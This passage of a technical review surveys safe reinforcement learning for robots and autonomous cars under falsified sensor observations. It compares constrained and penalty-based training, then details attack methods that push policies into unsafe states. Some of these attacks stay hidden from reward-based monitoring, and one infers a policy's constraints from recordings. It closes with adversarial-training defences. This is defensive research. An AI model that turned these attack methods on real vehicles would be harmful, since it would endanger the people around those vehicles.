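Here ε_C is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action in place of the old policy. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the excess can reach 1,400 ε_C. Even an ε_C of 0.01 would allow an excess of 14, which makes the bound useless for a limit of 2.

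The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. Achiam and colleagues rewarded simulated robots for running in a wide circle but required them to stay inside a narrower zone. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training. A Lagrangian baseline usually ended within the limit but exceeded it along the way. With a four-legged robot, this happened when the robot learned to run, about 350 updates in, and the baseline's penalty per unit of cost could not rise fast enough. Fixed penalties did worse on the same task. The robot accumulated very high costs with a penalty of 1 per unit of cost and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

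### Penalties and constraints in simulated traffic

Driving results are less favourable to constraints. In *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) propose RAIL, which blends in a safer command when estimated risk is high. They first compare it with older methods in MetaDrive without any attack. The older methods include two general-purpose learning algorithms: SAC (soft actor-critic), which reuses stored experience, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which learns from fresh experience and limits the size of each policy change. Each has one version with penalties in the reward and another with a Lagrangian constraint. The figures are means over five training runs with different random seeds, followed by the standard deviation.

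| Method | Return | Violations per test trip | Success rate | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, shaped reward | 385 ± 38 | 0.87 ± 1.47 | 0.83 ± 0.32 | 2,780 ± 970 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 352 ± 109 | 0.78 ± 0.58 | 0.71 ± 0.79 | 1,980 ± 750 |
| PPO, shaped reward | 305 ± 14 | 4.12 ± 1.24 | 0.67 ± 0.12 | 27,510 ± 3,860 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 299 ± 51 | 3.28 ± 0.38 | 0.52 ± 0.27 | 15,460 ± 5,130 |
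| CPO | 194 ± 109 | 1.71 ± 1.02 | 0.21 ± 0.29 | 4,360 ± 2,220 |

Within each pair, the constraint lowers violations in testing by 10 per cent for SAC and 20 per cent for PPO, but it also lowers the success rate by 12 and 15 percentage points respectively. The SAC difference of 0.09 violations is much smaller than the spread between seeds, so it is not evidence of an improvement. The PPO difference is about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence at most. The clearest gain is in PPO's training, where violations fall by 44 per cent, though this matters mainly for a vehicle that learns on real roads.

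A car can also have fewer violations because it covers less ground. Per 1,000 points of return, SAC had 2.3 violations with shaping and 2.2 with the constraint. CPO had 8.8, so its low count per trip is due in large part to how seldom it reached the destination. The algorithm mattered more than the choice between penalty and constraint, since PPO had more than four times as many violations as SAC with either method. A human driver in the same comparison had 0.03 violations per trip.

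These baseline figures are older than the RAIL paper. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) contains the same figures, and its CPO row matches the one Li and colleagues published in 2022. Wasif and colleagues state that all methods used the same observations as RAIL, with 72 distance readings, but *HAIM-DRL* describes a vector of 240. The baselines can therefore be compared with one another more reliably than with RAIL. One entry must also be wrong, because five success rates between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation of 0.79.

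In the 2022 runs, Li and colleagues found almost no difference for SAC, with 0.73 violations under shaping and 0.72 under the constraint. For PPO, violations fell from 3.41 under shaping to 1.18 under the constraint, again with a lower success rate. Whether constraints help therefore seems to depend on the algorithm, and for PPO the size of the benefit varied widely between the two sets of runs. The cost limit for the Lagrangian methods was 1, so PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on average even in the better set. The test roads differed from the training roads, so a policy that met the limit in training may still have exceeded it in testing.

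### Rewards written with attacks in mind

None of the methods so far includes a term for attacks. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026) asked whether the form of the reward affects how well a controller copes with attacks. They simulated a simple process with one input and one measured output, which the controller had to keep at a target value. The attacks added a growing bias to the measurement, amplified its noise, or froze it at the last value received, as in a denial of service. The learned policy controlled the process indirectly, by adjusting the settings of a PID controller or of a model predictive controller, which uses a model to plan several steps ahead.

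One of their rewards borrows from Lyapunov's theory of stability. A Lyapunov function V behaves like energy: it is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and if it always decreases, the system settles at the target. The reward pays for each decrease:

$$r_k = \kappa\,(V_{k-1} - V_k), \qquad V_k = e_k^2 + w\,I_k^2$$

Here e is the error, I is the error accumulated over time, and κ and w are weights. The other three rewards were an exponential penalty on the error, a linear penalty, and a "progressive" reward, which is given for each decrease in e² alone. All four also included penalties for abrupt or large control inputs.

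The Lyapunov reward is closer to an ordinary penalty than its name suggests. Summing it over time with discount factor γ gives

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^{k-1} r_k = \kappa\Big[V_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^{k-1}V_k\Big]$$

Since V₀ is fixed at the start, maximising this sum minimises the discounted total of V. The progressive reward works the same way but omits the accumulated error, a term that penalises persistent errors. Any difference in performance between the two rewards is likely due to that term.

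Garcés and colleagues ranked the Lyapunov reward first for resilience, followed by the exponential, progressive and linear rewards. Controllers trained with the progressive reward learned faster but recovered less well from attacks. Most results are presented as radar plots. One of the resilience scores is hard to interpret because it equals 1 minus the ratio of the squared error after recovery to the squared error before the attack, so a controller that returns exactly to its earlier accuracy scores 0. They give no stability proof, because rewarding a controller for lowering the Lyapunov function V does not ensure that V always falls. The ranking is a reason to try Lyapunov rewards on vehicles, where a controller must handle several sensors and other traffic.

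For a sensor attack, the training simulator also has to compute the error in the reward from the true output, even though the policy never receives that output. If the simulator used the falsified measurement instead, a controller that followed the false reading perfectly would earn the full reward.

Moradi, Alidoost Nia and Ebrahimi Atani (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework for Security Enhancement in Autonomous Vehicles*, put the attack itself into the reward. Their agent drives in the CARLA simulator, where a denial-of-service attack occurs with a probability of 20 per cent per episode. Besides steering and throttle, the agent can halve the throttle or fall back on the last valid sensor data. Its total reward is a weighted sum of a driving reward, which carries the larger weight, and a security reward:

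| | Agent responds | Agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Attack under way | +1 | −1 |
| No attack | −0.5 | +0.1 |

The agent cannot observe directly whether an attack is under way. It receives a warning signal that is right 90 per cent of the time and uses Bayes' rule to update its *belief*, the estimated probability of an attack. The belief starts at 0.2. One warning raises it to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69$$

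and a second raises it to 0.95. The system carries out a response only when the belief exceeds 0.5.

That threshold doesn't match the reward, because under the security reward alone, responding is worthwhile once the belief exceeds 0.23. Between 0.23 and 0.5, an agent can increase its reward by selecting a response that the system will not carry out. The belief update also has no term for an attack that begins partway through a drive. After a long run of clear signals, the belief is close to zero and takes about as many attacked steps to recover. This is harmless if attacks last for the whole episode, but on a real road it could delay the response until long after it was needed.

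Moradi and colleagues also designed the driving reward to discourage a car that never moves. An episode ends with a 10-point penalty if the speed stays below 1 km/h for more than ten seconds. The rule applies during attacks too, so the agent learns to avoid stopping and waiting even when that might be the safest choice.

Their conclusion reports 38 per cent fewer collisions and 92 per cent of planned functionality preserved under attack. However, the results section plots only the agent's progress in training. The distance covered per episode rose from 11 metres to nearly 90, while the average deviation from the lane centre doubled from about 0.2 to 0.4 metres. The section gives no collision counts and no results for the policies the agent is said to outperform, so readers cannot tell how much of the reported improvement came from the security reward.

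## Testing a trained policy with false observations

Researchers can test how a trained policy behaves under attack by keeping the policy fixed, falsifying its observations and counting the unsafe steps. Reward curves from training do not show this behavior. When Liu and colleagues ran this test on policies that had stayed within their cost limits, some of them violated safety constraints for most of each run while earning more reward than before.

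### Why more reward can mean more danger

Let π* be the policy that earns the most reward within the cost limit d. Liu and colleagues call a policy *tempting* if it earns more reward than π*. Every tempting policy exceeds the limit, because no policy within it earns more than π*. The fast policy in the earlier example is tempting because it earns 100 at a cost of 5, while the best permitted mixture of fast and slow trips earns 85 at a cost of 2.

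The proof that π* sits at the limit uses the same kind of mixing. Suppose a tempting policy π′ exists and π* has a cost below d. The car could then follow π′ on a share α of its trips and π* on the rest, with

$$\alpha = \frac{d - J_C(\pi^*)}{J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi^*)}$$

The average cost would be exactly d and the average reward would be higher than that of π*, so π* could not have been the best permitted policy.

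An attacker can exploit this because a policy that acts on false observations ν(s) still assigns an action to every true state, so it amounts to a different policy, written π∘ν. If false observations raise the reward of π* at all, π*∘ν is tempting and must exceed the limit. In the example, false readings make the car drive fast on half its trips instead of a quarter, which raises its reward from 85 to 90 and its cost from 2 to 3.

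Anyone monitoring only the reward would see an improvement. Liu and colleagues point out that speed and progress are usually easy to measure, while a safety violation may go undetected until the car hits something. Engineers also tend to set alarms for poor performance and rarely for unusually good performance.

The proof assumes that the policy is exactly optimal and that the perturbation set is large enough for the attacker to raise the policy's reward. Trained policies are never quite optimal, so an attack could in principle raise a trained policy's reward while keeping it within the limit. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

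### Choosing the false observation

The simplest test attack picks a false observation at random from the perturbation set B(s). Three others search B(s) for the observation that maximises some quantity:

$$\nu_{\text{MAD}}(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde s \in B(s)} D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big]$$

$$\nu_{\text{MC}}(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big], \qquad \nu_{\text{MR}}(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big]$$

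The *maximum action difference* (MAD) attack, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed for ordinary reinforcement learning, searches for the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, using D_KL to measure how far apart the two distributions are. Liu and colleagues added the *maximum-cost* (MC) and *maximum-reward* (MR) attacks, which use critics for future cost and future reward. Both critics take as input the true state s, from which the car moves, and the action that the policy chose from the false state.

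Suppose a car is following another at a distance of 20 metres, and the attacker can report any gap from 18 to 22 metres. The policy brakes firmly if the reported gap is 18 metres and speeds up a little if it is 22. The MAD attack reports 18 because that changes the action more, and the car drops back to a safer distance. The maximum-cost attack reports 22, and the maximum-reward attack does too if the reward is for progress.

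The MC and MR attacks require access to the policy, its critics and the true state. They are still not the worst possible attacks, because the critics assume that the policy will act on true observations from the next step on. All four attacks use the same ε at every step. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TCRL* that such tests miss perturbations that build up over time.

### Results on undefended policies

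Liu and colleagues tested a simulated car, a drone and a four-legged "ant" on two tasks. The Run task rewards speed between two boundaries and assigns a cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. The Circle task is like the one used to test CPO and assigns a cost for leaving the inner zone. They trained each robot using PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 5 and a PID controller to adjust the multiplier. Each entry below is a mean over five training runs with 50 test episodes each. Every number in the observation could be wrong by up to ε, which was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the others.

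| Task | Cost, no attack | Random | MAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward | Reward, no attack → maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 16.7 | 0.04 | 184.0 | 184.1 | 561 → 625 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 346 → 359 |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 65.6 | 120.7 | 703 → 714 |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 | 447 → 296 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 707 → 122 |
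| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 | 187 → 232 |

A Car-Run episode lasts 200 steps, so a cost of 184 means the car was in violation for about nine tenths of the episode. The reward, which in this task is mostly distance covered, rose by 11 per cent.

A policy with a cost of 0.16 and a limit of 5 probably had so little protection because the cost measures only how often the car breaks the speed limit, not how close it comes the rest of the time. A car that always drives just below the speed limit has a cost of zero, but if it drives slightly faster, nearly every step counts as a violation. Two policies that have the same cost when not attacked can therefore differ greatly under attack. Random errors alone pushed four of the six policies over the cost limit.

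The attack raised the reward in four tasks but cut it by a third in Car-Circle and by more than four fifths in Drone-Circle. Any performance monitor should have detected those two drops.

The maximum-reward attack also caused far more violations than the maximum-cost attack in three tasks. A perfect maximum-cost attack would cause at least as many violations as any other attack, so the practical version must be much weaker than the worst case, and a policy that stays safe under it may still be unsafe. Liu and colleagues suspect that the result depends heavily on each critic's accuracy. A cost critic trained on a policy that rarely breaks the rules has few violations to learn from, while a reward critic gets useful data at every step.

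Policies trained with other algorithms had the same weakness, though to very different degrees. In Car-Run, the maximum-cost attack raised the cost from below 1 to 27 for FOCOPS and 23 for CVPO, two other safe reinforcement learning methods. For SAC-Lagrangian, the cost rose from below 1 to between 42 and 168, depending on how much randomness the training encouraged.

### What the bounds say

Liu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the harm from one false observation. It depends on how smoothly the policy responds to its input. Let L (a new constant, unrelated to the Lagrangian) be such that changing the observation by ε shifts the probability of any set of actions by at most Lε. Let p_s be the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state on the next step, and C_m the largest cost of a single step. If the attacker falsifies only the observation at state s,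 then

$$\tilde V_c(s) - V_c(s) \;\le\; 2L\varepsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

V_c(s) is the expected discounted cost from state s without the attack, and Ṽ_c(s) is the same cost with the attack. The factor 2Lε bounds the total change in the action probabilities. The bracket bounds the cost of any action, with one term for the next step and one for all later steps.

With L = 1, ε = 0.05, p_s = 0.1, C_m = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1 × (0.1 + 99), or about 9.9. For comparison, a car that is unsafe on every step forever has a discounted cost of 100.

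Nearly all of the 9.9 comes from the second term, which allows for one wrong action leaving the car permanently unsafe, even after the attack stops. A car that receives true readings again will usually recover. If its expected future cost after the attack never exceeds 1, the same derivation gives 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.99), or about 0.11, which is 90 times smaller.

For an attack on every step of an episode, the bound becomes

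$$J_C(\pi\circ\nu) \;\le\; d + 2L\varepsilon C_m\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(\max_s p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With the same numbers, the bound allows a cost about 20,600 over the limit, although no policy can have a cost above 100. To guarantee an excess of at most 1, Lε would have to be about 0.00005, a thousandth of the value used here. Liu and colleagues describe the bounds as tight because the excess vanishes when ε or L is zero, but that is little evidence that they are tight at realistic values. The bounds also require some randomness in the policy. If a policy is deterministic, even a tiny change in its action moves all the probability from one action to another, so no finite L works.

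The bounds are more useful as design advice. Halving L lowers them as much as halving ε, so a policy should respond smoothly to its inputs. Liu and colleagues also read the p_s term as a reason to keep away from unsafe states. Lowering p_s from 0.1 to 0 only reduces the bound from 9.91 to 9.90, but experiments by Fan and colleagues give better evidence for this advice. They attacked Car-Run policies trained with FOCOPS, which drove more slowly and earned 7 to 15 per cent less reward than a standard PPO-Lagrangian policy. The FOCOPS policies' cost stayed at zero up to ε = 0.10. At ε = 0.20 it was between 29 and 68, against 257 for the standard policy.

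### When a lower reward keeps the car safe

Lowering the reward can be the wrong goal for an attack used to test safety. Research on ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives attacks this goal, and *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still does. The MAD attack reduced the Car-Run reward from 561 to 501 but left the cost near zero, because a slower car does not break the speed limit. When Liu and colleagues built an attack that minimised reward directly, the average cost stayed below 1.2 in all four tasks they reported, so an engineer who ran only this test would conclude that the policies were safe.

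One attempt to improve the MAD attack applied it only when the expected future cost was high. This raised the cost from 4.9 to 21.9 in Car-Circle but lowered it from 48.3 to 1.8 in Drone-Run. Overall, the change helped the attacker in three tasks and hurt in three, so timing the attack better does not make up for an objective that ignores safety.

Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain the problem for policies trained on a formal specification. Their robots have to reach a goal eventually and keep clear of hazards throughout. They write this in *signal temporal logic*, a language for requirements on how signals change over time, which also yields a numerical score. The score is the smaller of two margins:

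$$\rho = \min(A, B)$$

A, the margin for reaching the goal, is negative until the robot arrives. B, the smallest safety margin so far, is positive as long as the robot has been safe. While the robot is safely on its way, A is smaller than B, so an attacker who wants to lower ρ lowers A. This keeps the robot away from its goal without bringing it closer to a hazard.

The argument fails when lowering the reward also makes the policy less safe. In a test with a cart that balances a pole, a learned reward-lowering attack made every run fail at ε = 0.03, while Jiang and colleagues' own safety-directed attack left 54 per cent of runs successful. The same could be true of a driving reward with a very large crash penalty, because causing a crash would be the surest way to lower the reward.

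### Reversing the safety constraint

Jiang and colleagues target safety directly by reversing the safety constraint. They train an adversary to make the robot violate it, which yields a harmful action for each state. The attack then looks for a false observation, within ε of the true one, that brings the robot's action as close as possible to the harmful one. An attacker who knows the equations of motion can calculate the harmful action without training an adversary. An attacker who does not know the policy can train a substitute policy in the same environment. In every case the attacker knows the safety specification and can alter every sensor.

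They ran 500 trials per setting. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation at ε = 0.15, for policies trained on the specification and for PPO-Lagrangian. PointGoal is a navigation task with three hazards, and this version of CarCircle has a wall to avoid. Before any attack, the specification-trained policies violated their constraint in under 2 per cent of runs.

| Attack | PointGoal, specification | CarCircle, specification | PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian | CarCircle, PPO-Lagrangian |
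|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed constraint, policy and motion known | 74.6 | 90.4 | 72.6 | 65.8 |
| Reversed constraint, policy known | 62.4 | 32.6 | 76.2 | 49.0 |
| Reversed constraint, motion known | 52.0 | 26.8 | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| Reversed constraint, neither known | 38.6 | 19.2 | 19.8 | 22.0 |
| Best of MAD and two reward-lowering attacks, neither known | 11.4 | 16.8 | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Maximum cost, neither known | – | – | 23.6 | 54.3 |
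| Maximum reward, neither known | – | – | 20.9 | 22.2 |

Attacks are much more effective when the attacker knows the policy, so testing without that knowledge can seriously underestimate the danger. Without it, Jiang and colleagues' attack still beats the reward-lowering ones at this ε, as they stress, but the maximum-cost attack beats theirs on all four training algorithms they tried and in both tasks. On this evidence, the maximum-cost attack is the better choice for a designer who can run only one test without access to the policy.

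Jiang and colleagues also define stealth differently from Liu and colleagues, who judge it by whether the true reward is maintained. Jiang and colleagues require only that progress towards the goal, as calculated from the false readings, does not look worse. The robot's own monitor may then show good progress when there is none. In CarCircle, the attack with full knowledge cut the share of runs that met the goal to 4.8 per cent, which an outside observer would notice immediately.

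### Learning an attack from recordings

Fan and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the reversed-constraint work, asked how much an attacker could do with even less information. Their attacker never sees the policy or its critics, cannot query the policy, and does not know the safety constraint. Its only information about the target is 20 recorded episodes of normal, safe operation. The attacker also needs an environment to train in and must know the task's reward.

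The method infers the constraint by comparing recordings of the policy with the behavior of a learner that pursues the same reward. States that the learner often enters but the recorded policy avoids are probably forbidden. The attacker also learns a substitute policy and a model of the robot's motion, and uses them with the inferred constraint to choose false observations.

Across five simulated environments with three values of ε each, this attack caused more violations than random errors in 12 of 15 cases. In seven of those, it also caused more than the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, which had access to the target's own critics. The three exceptions were on Car-Run and Drone-Run at smaller values of ε. A safety test should always include random errors, because a sophisticated attack can be weaker than they are.

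Keeping recordings of the deployed policy private would not help much. When Fan and colleagues used recordings of a different policy trained for the same task, the median cost was 1.03 times as high as with recordings of the policy under attack.

In Fan and colleagues' MetaDrive driving tests, the cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9 while the return barely changed, from 256.5 to 246.7. But this cost counts only steps above 10 km/h, in episodes of up to 1,001 steps, and excludes collisions and leaving the road. Drone-Run is a less convincing example of a hidden attack. Fan and colleagues cite the growth in return from 829 to 964 as ε increased as evidence that reward can mask danger, but the same policy earned 1,137 without an attack.

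Total cost can mislead, as it did in Drone-Circle. As ε grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step nearly tripled, from 0.092 to 0.264. But the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4 to 94 per cent, so the total cost fell at the larger values of ε. A test report should therefore give the cost per step and the share of episodes that ended early alongside the total cost.

Fan and colleagues then attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. They had trained its policy on the robot itself with PPO-Lagrangian. The policy receives 128 numbers that summarise the camera image, plus speed and turning rate, and controls throttle and steering. Each trial lasted up to 300 steps, with ε = 0.1.

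| Condition | Segments that ended off the track |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0 of 20 |
| Random errors | 0 of 5 |
| Two MAD-type attacks, using a substitute policy | 10 of 25 |
| Maximum cost, using the target's cost critic | 3 of 10 |
| Attack learned from recordings | 17 of 19 |

Half of the segments under the recording-based attack lasted at most 93 steps. The maximum-cost attack did poorly because the cost critic's output barely changed within the allowed range, so the attack mostly reduced the throttle. This supports the suspicion that a policy can do well on this test because the critic is inaccurate rather than because the policy is robust. Only five segments were run with random errors, but the robot also stayed on the track in nine more at ε = 0.2, while an attack with access to the policy forced it off in all nine of its segments.

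The attacker in this trial changed the 130 numbers that reached the policy, which someone could do after compromising the robot's perception software. Fan and colleagues did not try the much harder attack of producing the same changes by placing something in front of the camera.

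## Training a policy to stay safe under false observations

All the policies in these tests had learned from true readings. The obvious remedy is to train them on false ones. Early attempts at this produced robots that could barely walk, and a later method protected reward but did little for safety. The methods that do protect safety teach the policy to keep a safety margin, which lowers its reward.

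### A true world behind false readings

Zhang and colleagues formalized the problem in 2020 as a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, which adds the perturbation set B(s) to an ordinary Markov decision process. The policy acts on the false reading ν(s), but the next state and the reward depend on the true state s, so a false reading does harm only through the action it causes. Standard models of partial observation don't fit because they assume that readings arise with fixed probabilities, while this attacker picks whichever reading does the most harm.

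A one-step example shows how false observations affect what counts as the best policy. A stationary car may or may not be blocking the lane, and the attacker can report either. Braking for a real car or driving on in an empty lane earns a reward of 1, and the wrong action earns 0.

| Policy | Expected reward, car is real | Expected reward, lane is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the reading | 0 | 0 |
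| Always brake | 1 | 0 |
| Always drive on | 0 | 1 |
| Brake half the time, whatever the reading | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Believing the reading is ideal without an attacker, but it is now the worst choice. No deterministic policy does as well as the coin toss in both situations, and no policy of any kind is best in both, because the two expected rewards never add up to more than 1. Zhang and colleagues proved the same two facts with a three-state example. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state, but under attack there may be no *stationary* policy (one that depends only on the current observation) that is best in every state.

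Averaging over starting conditions, as a CMDP does, makes the policies comparable again. If the car is real nine times in ten, always braking has the highest average. But the best policy depends on how common real cars are, so a policy trained with the wrong proportion of them may make the wrong trade-off.

A policy can defend itself better if it uses memory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that once the attacker's rule is fixed, the policy faces a problem with a hidden state, and past readings and actions carry information about that state. If the following car drives at 25 metres per second, a real stationary car 18 metres ahead must have been 20.5 metres ahead a tenth of a second earlier. A phantom car that suddenly appears at 18 metres is inconsistent with the previous reading.

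Their example is a small grid with a target and several traps, where the attacker can shift the agent's reported position by one cell. The agent's policy was a simple table that was optimal for true readings, but the best attack repeatedly drove the agent into a trap. Since the table contained no neural network, better networks alone cannot solve the problem. A planner that used the history of readings found a policy that was robust to the same attacker. In the 2021 experiments, a policy network with built-in memory (an LSTM) could also be more robust than one without.

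### Smoothing the policy's response

Zhang and colleagues' first practical method, from 2020, makes the policy respond less to small changes in its input. It rests on a bound whose constant Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, later corrected:

$$J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi\circ\nu^*) \;\le\; \frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)\Big]$$

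The left side is the reward lost to the worst attack ν*. D_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two action distributions give to the same set of actions, and r_max is the largest possible absolute reward in a step. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 20,000 r_max. No attack can reduce the total reward by more than 200 r_max, so the bound is informative only if a false reading shifts the action probabilities by less than one per cent on average. The bound is most useful as a reason to keep that shift small.

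To do so, the method adds a penalty to the training objective. For a policy that draws one action from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty in state s is

$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} \frac{\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the policy chooses an average acceleration of 0 at a gap of 20 metres but −1 at a reported gap of 18 metres. The penalty is then 2. If the acceleration changed by only 0.2, the penalty would be 0.08. An ordinary gradient search for the worst ŝ can't move from the true observation, because the penalty's slope is zero there. Zhang and colleagues therefore either add random noise to the search or calculate an outer bound on the network's output over all of B(s).

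On simulated walking robots, they compared this penalty with plain adversarial training, which here means attacking half the training steps. Each table cell gives the reward without an attack and then under the strongest of five attacks.

| Robot | Standard PPO | Adversarial training | Smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 → 733 | 174 → 42 | 3,523 → 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | 4,912 → 2,468 |
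| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 6,624 → 6,074 |

In these runs, the penalty helped even without an attack, while adversarial training ruined the robots' performance. But the attacker used in that training was poorly designed, because it searched for the false observation with the lowest value. Such an observation describes a bad situation, but it is dangerous only if it causes a bad action in the real one. The result is therefore evidence against this version of adversarial training more than against adversarial training in general.

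### Training against an attacker that learns

The 2021 paper replaced that attacker with a trained one. While the policy is held fixed, it is part of the attacker's environment, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the attacker. The attacker's action is the false observation, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. Training alternates between the attacker and the policy, so the policy always trains against an attacker adapted to its latest weaknesses.

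This attacker does not need access to the policy's internals, but it must be able to run the policy many times. It is also much stronger than earlier attacks. On two simulated robots, an earlier attack made the robot stop moving and earn less than a tenth of its usual reward, while the learned attack made it run in the wrong direction and earn a large negative reward. Alternating training beat the smoothness penalty in a few of the four environments tested, and combining the two gave the best results. This fits the grid example, because the penalty corrects the network's erratic responses, while the attacker exposes decisions that are unwise even when the network responds smoothly.

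### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Later work added other penalties. *Radial* trains the policy on a pessimistic version of its usual objective, in which good actions get the lowest probability an attack could give them and bad actions the highest. *WocaR-RL* trains a critic to estimate the return under the worst attack and favours actions with high estimates. Researchers had noticed that both methods worked better with the smoothness penalty added, but had no clear explanation. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues gave one by deriving an upper bound on the reward lost to the worst attack for each method. Each bound is the sum of the method's own term and a smoothness term, so minimising only the method's own term does not stop the smoothness term from growing.

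They also reinterpreted the fixed penalty weight, which engineers usually choose by trying several values, as a Lagrange multiplier that never updates. Their RaC ("robustness as a constraint") methods instead set a tolerance, such as losing at most 20 per cent of the return under attack, and raise or lower the weight during training, as the Lagrangian method does for cost. A variant called RaC-Mono requires that the worst-case return not fall at any update.

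The table shows the lowest average return under three families of learned attacks, with 2,328 separately configured attackers for each method and robot.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| RaC version of it | 4,802 | 1,074 | 3,866 |
| Radial | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| Radial with smoothness penalty | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| RaC version of Radial | 3,728 | 1,487 | 4,644 |
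| WocaR-RL | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL with smoothness penalty | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 4,670 | 1,157 | 1,603 |

Adding the smoothness penalty helped in all six comparisons. A self-adjusting weight gave the best result for each robot, but a different RaC method performed best on HalfCheetah than on the other two robots. On HalfCheetah, the RaC version of Radial also did worse than plain Radial.

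The tolerance is not guaranteed to hold either. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, the RaC version of Radial lost 37 per cent of its clean return on HalfCheetah and 43 per cent on Hopper, though the comparison is rough because the tolerance applies to discounted returns. The training procedure drops some terms of the bound and estimates others from recent data, which Andam and colleagues acknowledge can lead to violations.

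The Walker2d column also suggests that testing against only a few attacks can overstate a policy's robustness. In 2020, a policy trained with the smoothness penalty scored 2,468 points under the strongest of five attacks. Andam and colleagues' version, at the same ε, scored only 401 against a much larger set of attacks. The policies came from separate training runs, so the larger set may not explain the whole difference.

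### Adversarial training with a cost limit

None of these methods includes a safety cost. Liu and colleagues added one by requiring the policy to meet its cost limit on the corrupted runs themselves:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi\circ\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi\circ\nu)\le d\;\;\text{for every allowed } \nu$$

Their training loop has three steps:

1. Collect runs in which the policy acts on false observations from the current attacker, and record the true reward and cost.
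2. Use those runs to update the policy and the multiplier λ by the Lagrangian method.
3. Retrain the critics that the attacker uses, widen ε a little, and repeat.

The attacker uses either the maximum-cost or the maximum-reward attack from the earlier tests. Widening the attack gradually matters because a full-strength attacker at the start can keep the policy from exploring and learning the task.

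The next table compares the standard policies with policies trained this way. "Highest cost" is the larger of the average costs under the two attacks, and the limit is 5.

| Task | Clean reward: standard | Trained on max. cost | Trained on max. reward | Highest cost: standard | Trained on max. cost | Trained on max. reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 506 | 498 | 184.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
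| Drone-Run | 346 | 263 | 226 | 79.0 | 13.5 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 615 | 596 | 120.7 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270 | 275 | 89.2 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310 | 358 | 24.1 | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 122 | 123 | 80.6 | 9.0 | 5.7 |

In Car-Run, adversarial training almost eliminates the violations and lowers clean reward by 10 per cent. The attack still makes the car drive faster. The policy trained on the maximum-cost attack earns 506 without an attack and 553 under that attack, which is still less than the 561 that the standard policy earns without an attack. The trained policy has learned to drive slowly enough that the extra speed causes almost no violations.

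Staying safe reduces the clean reward far more in other tasks, by about 40 per cent in Car-Circle and by half or more in Drone-Circle. This is likely because the rewarded circle lies outside the permitted zone, so any distance the agent keeps from the boundary directly reduces its reward.

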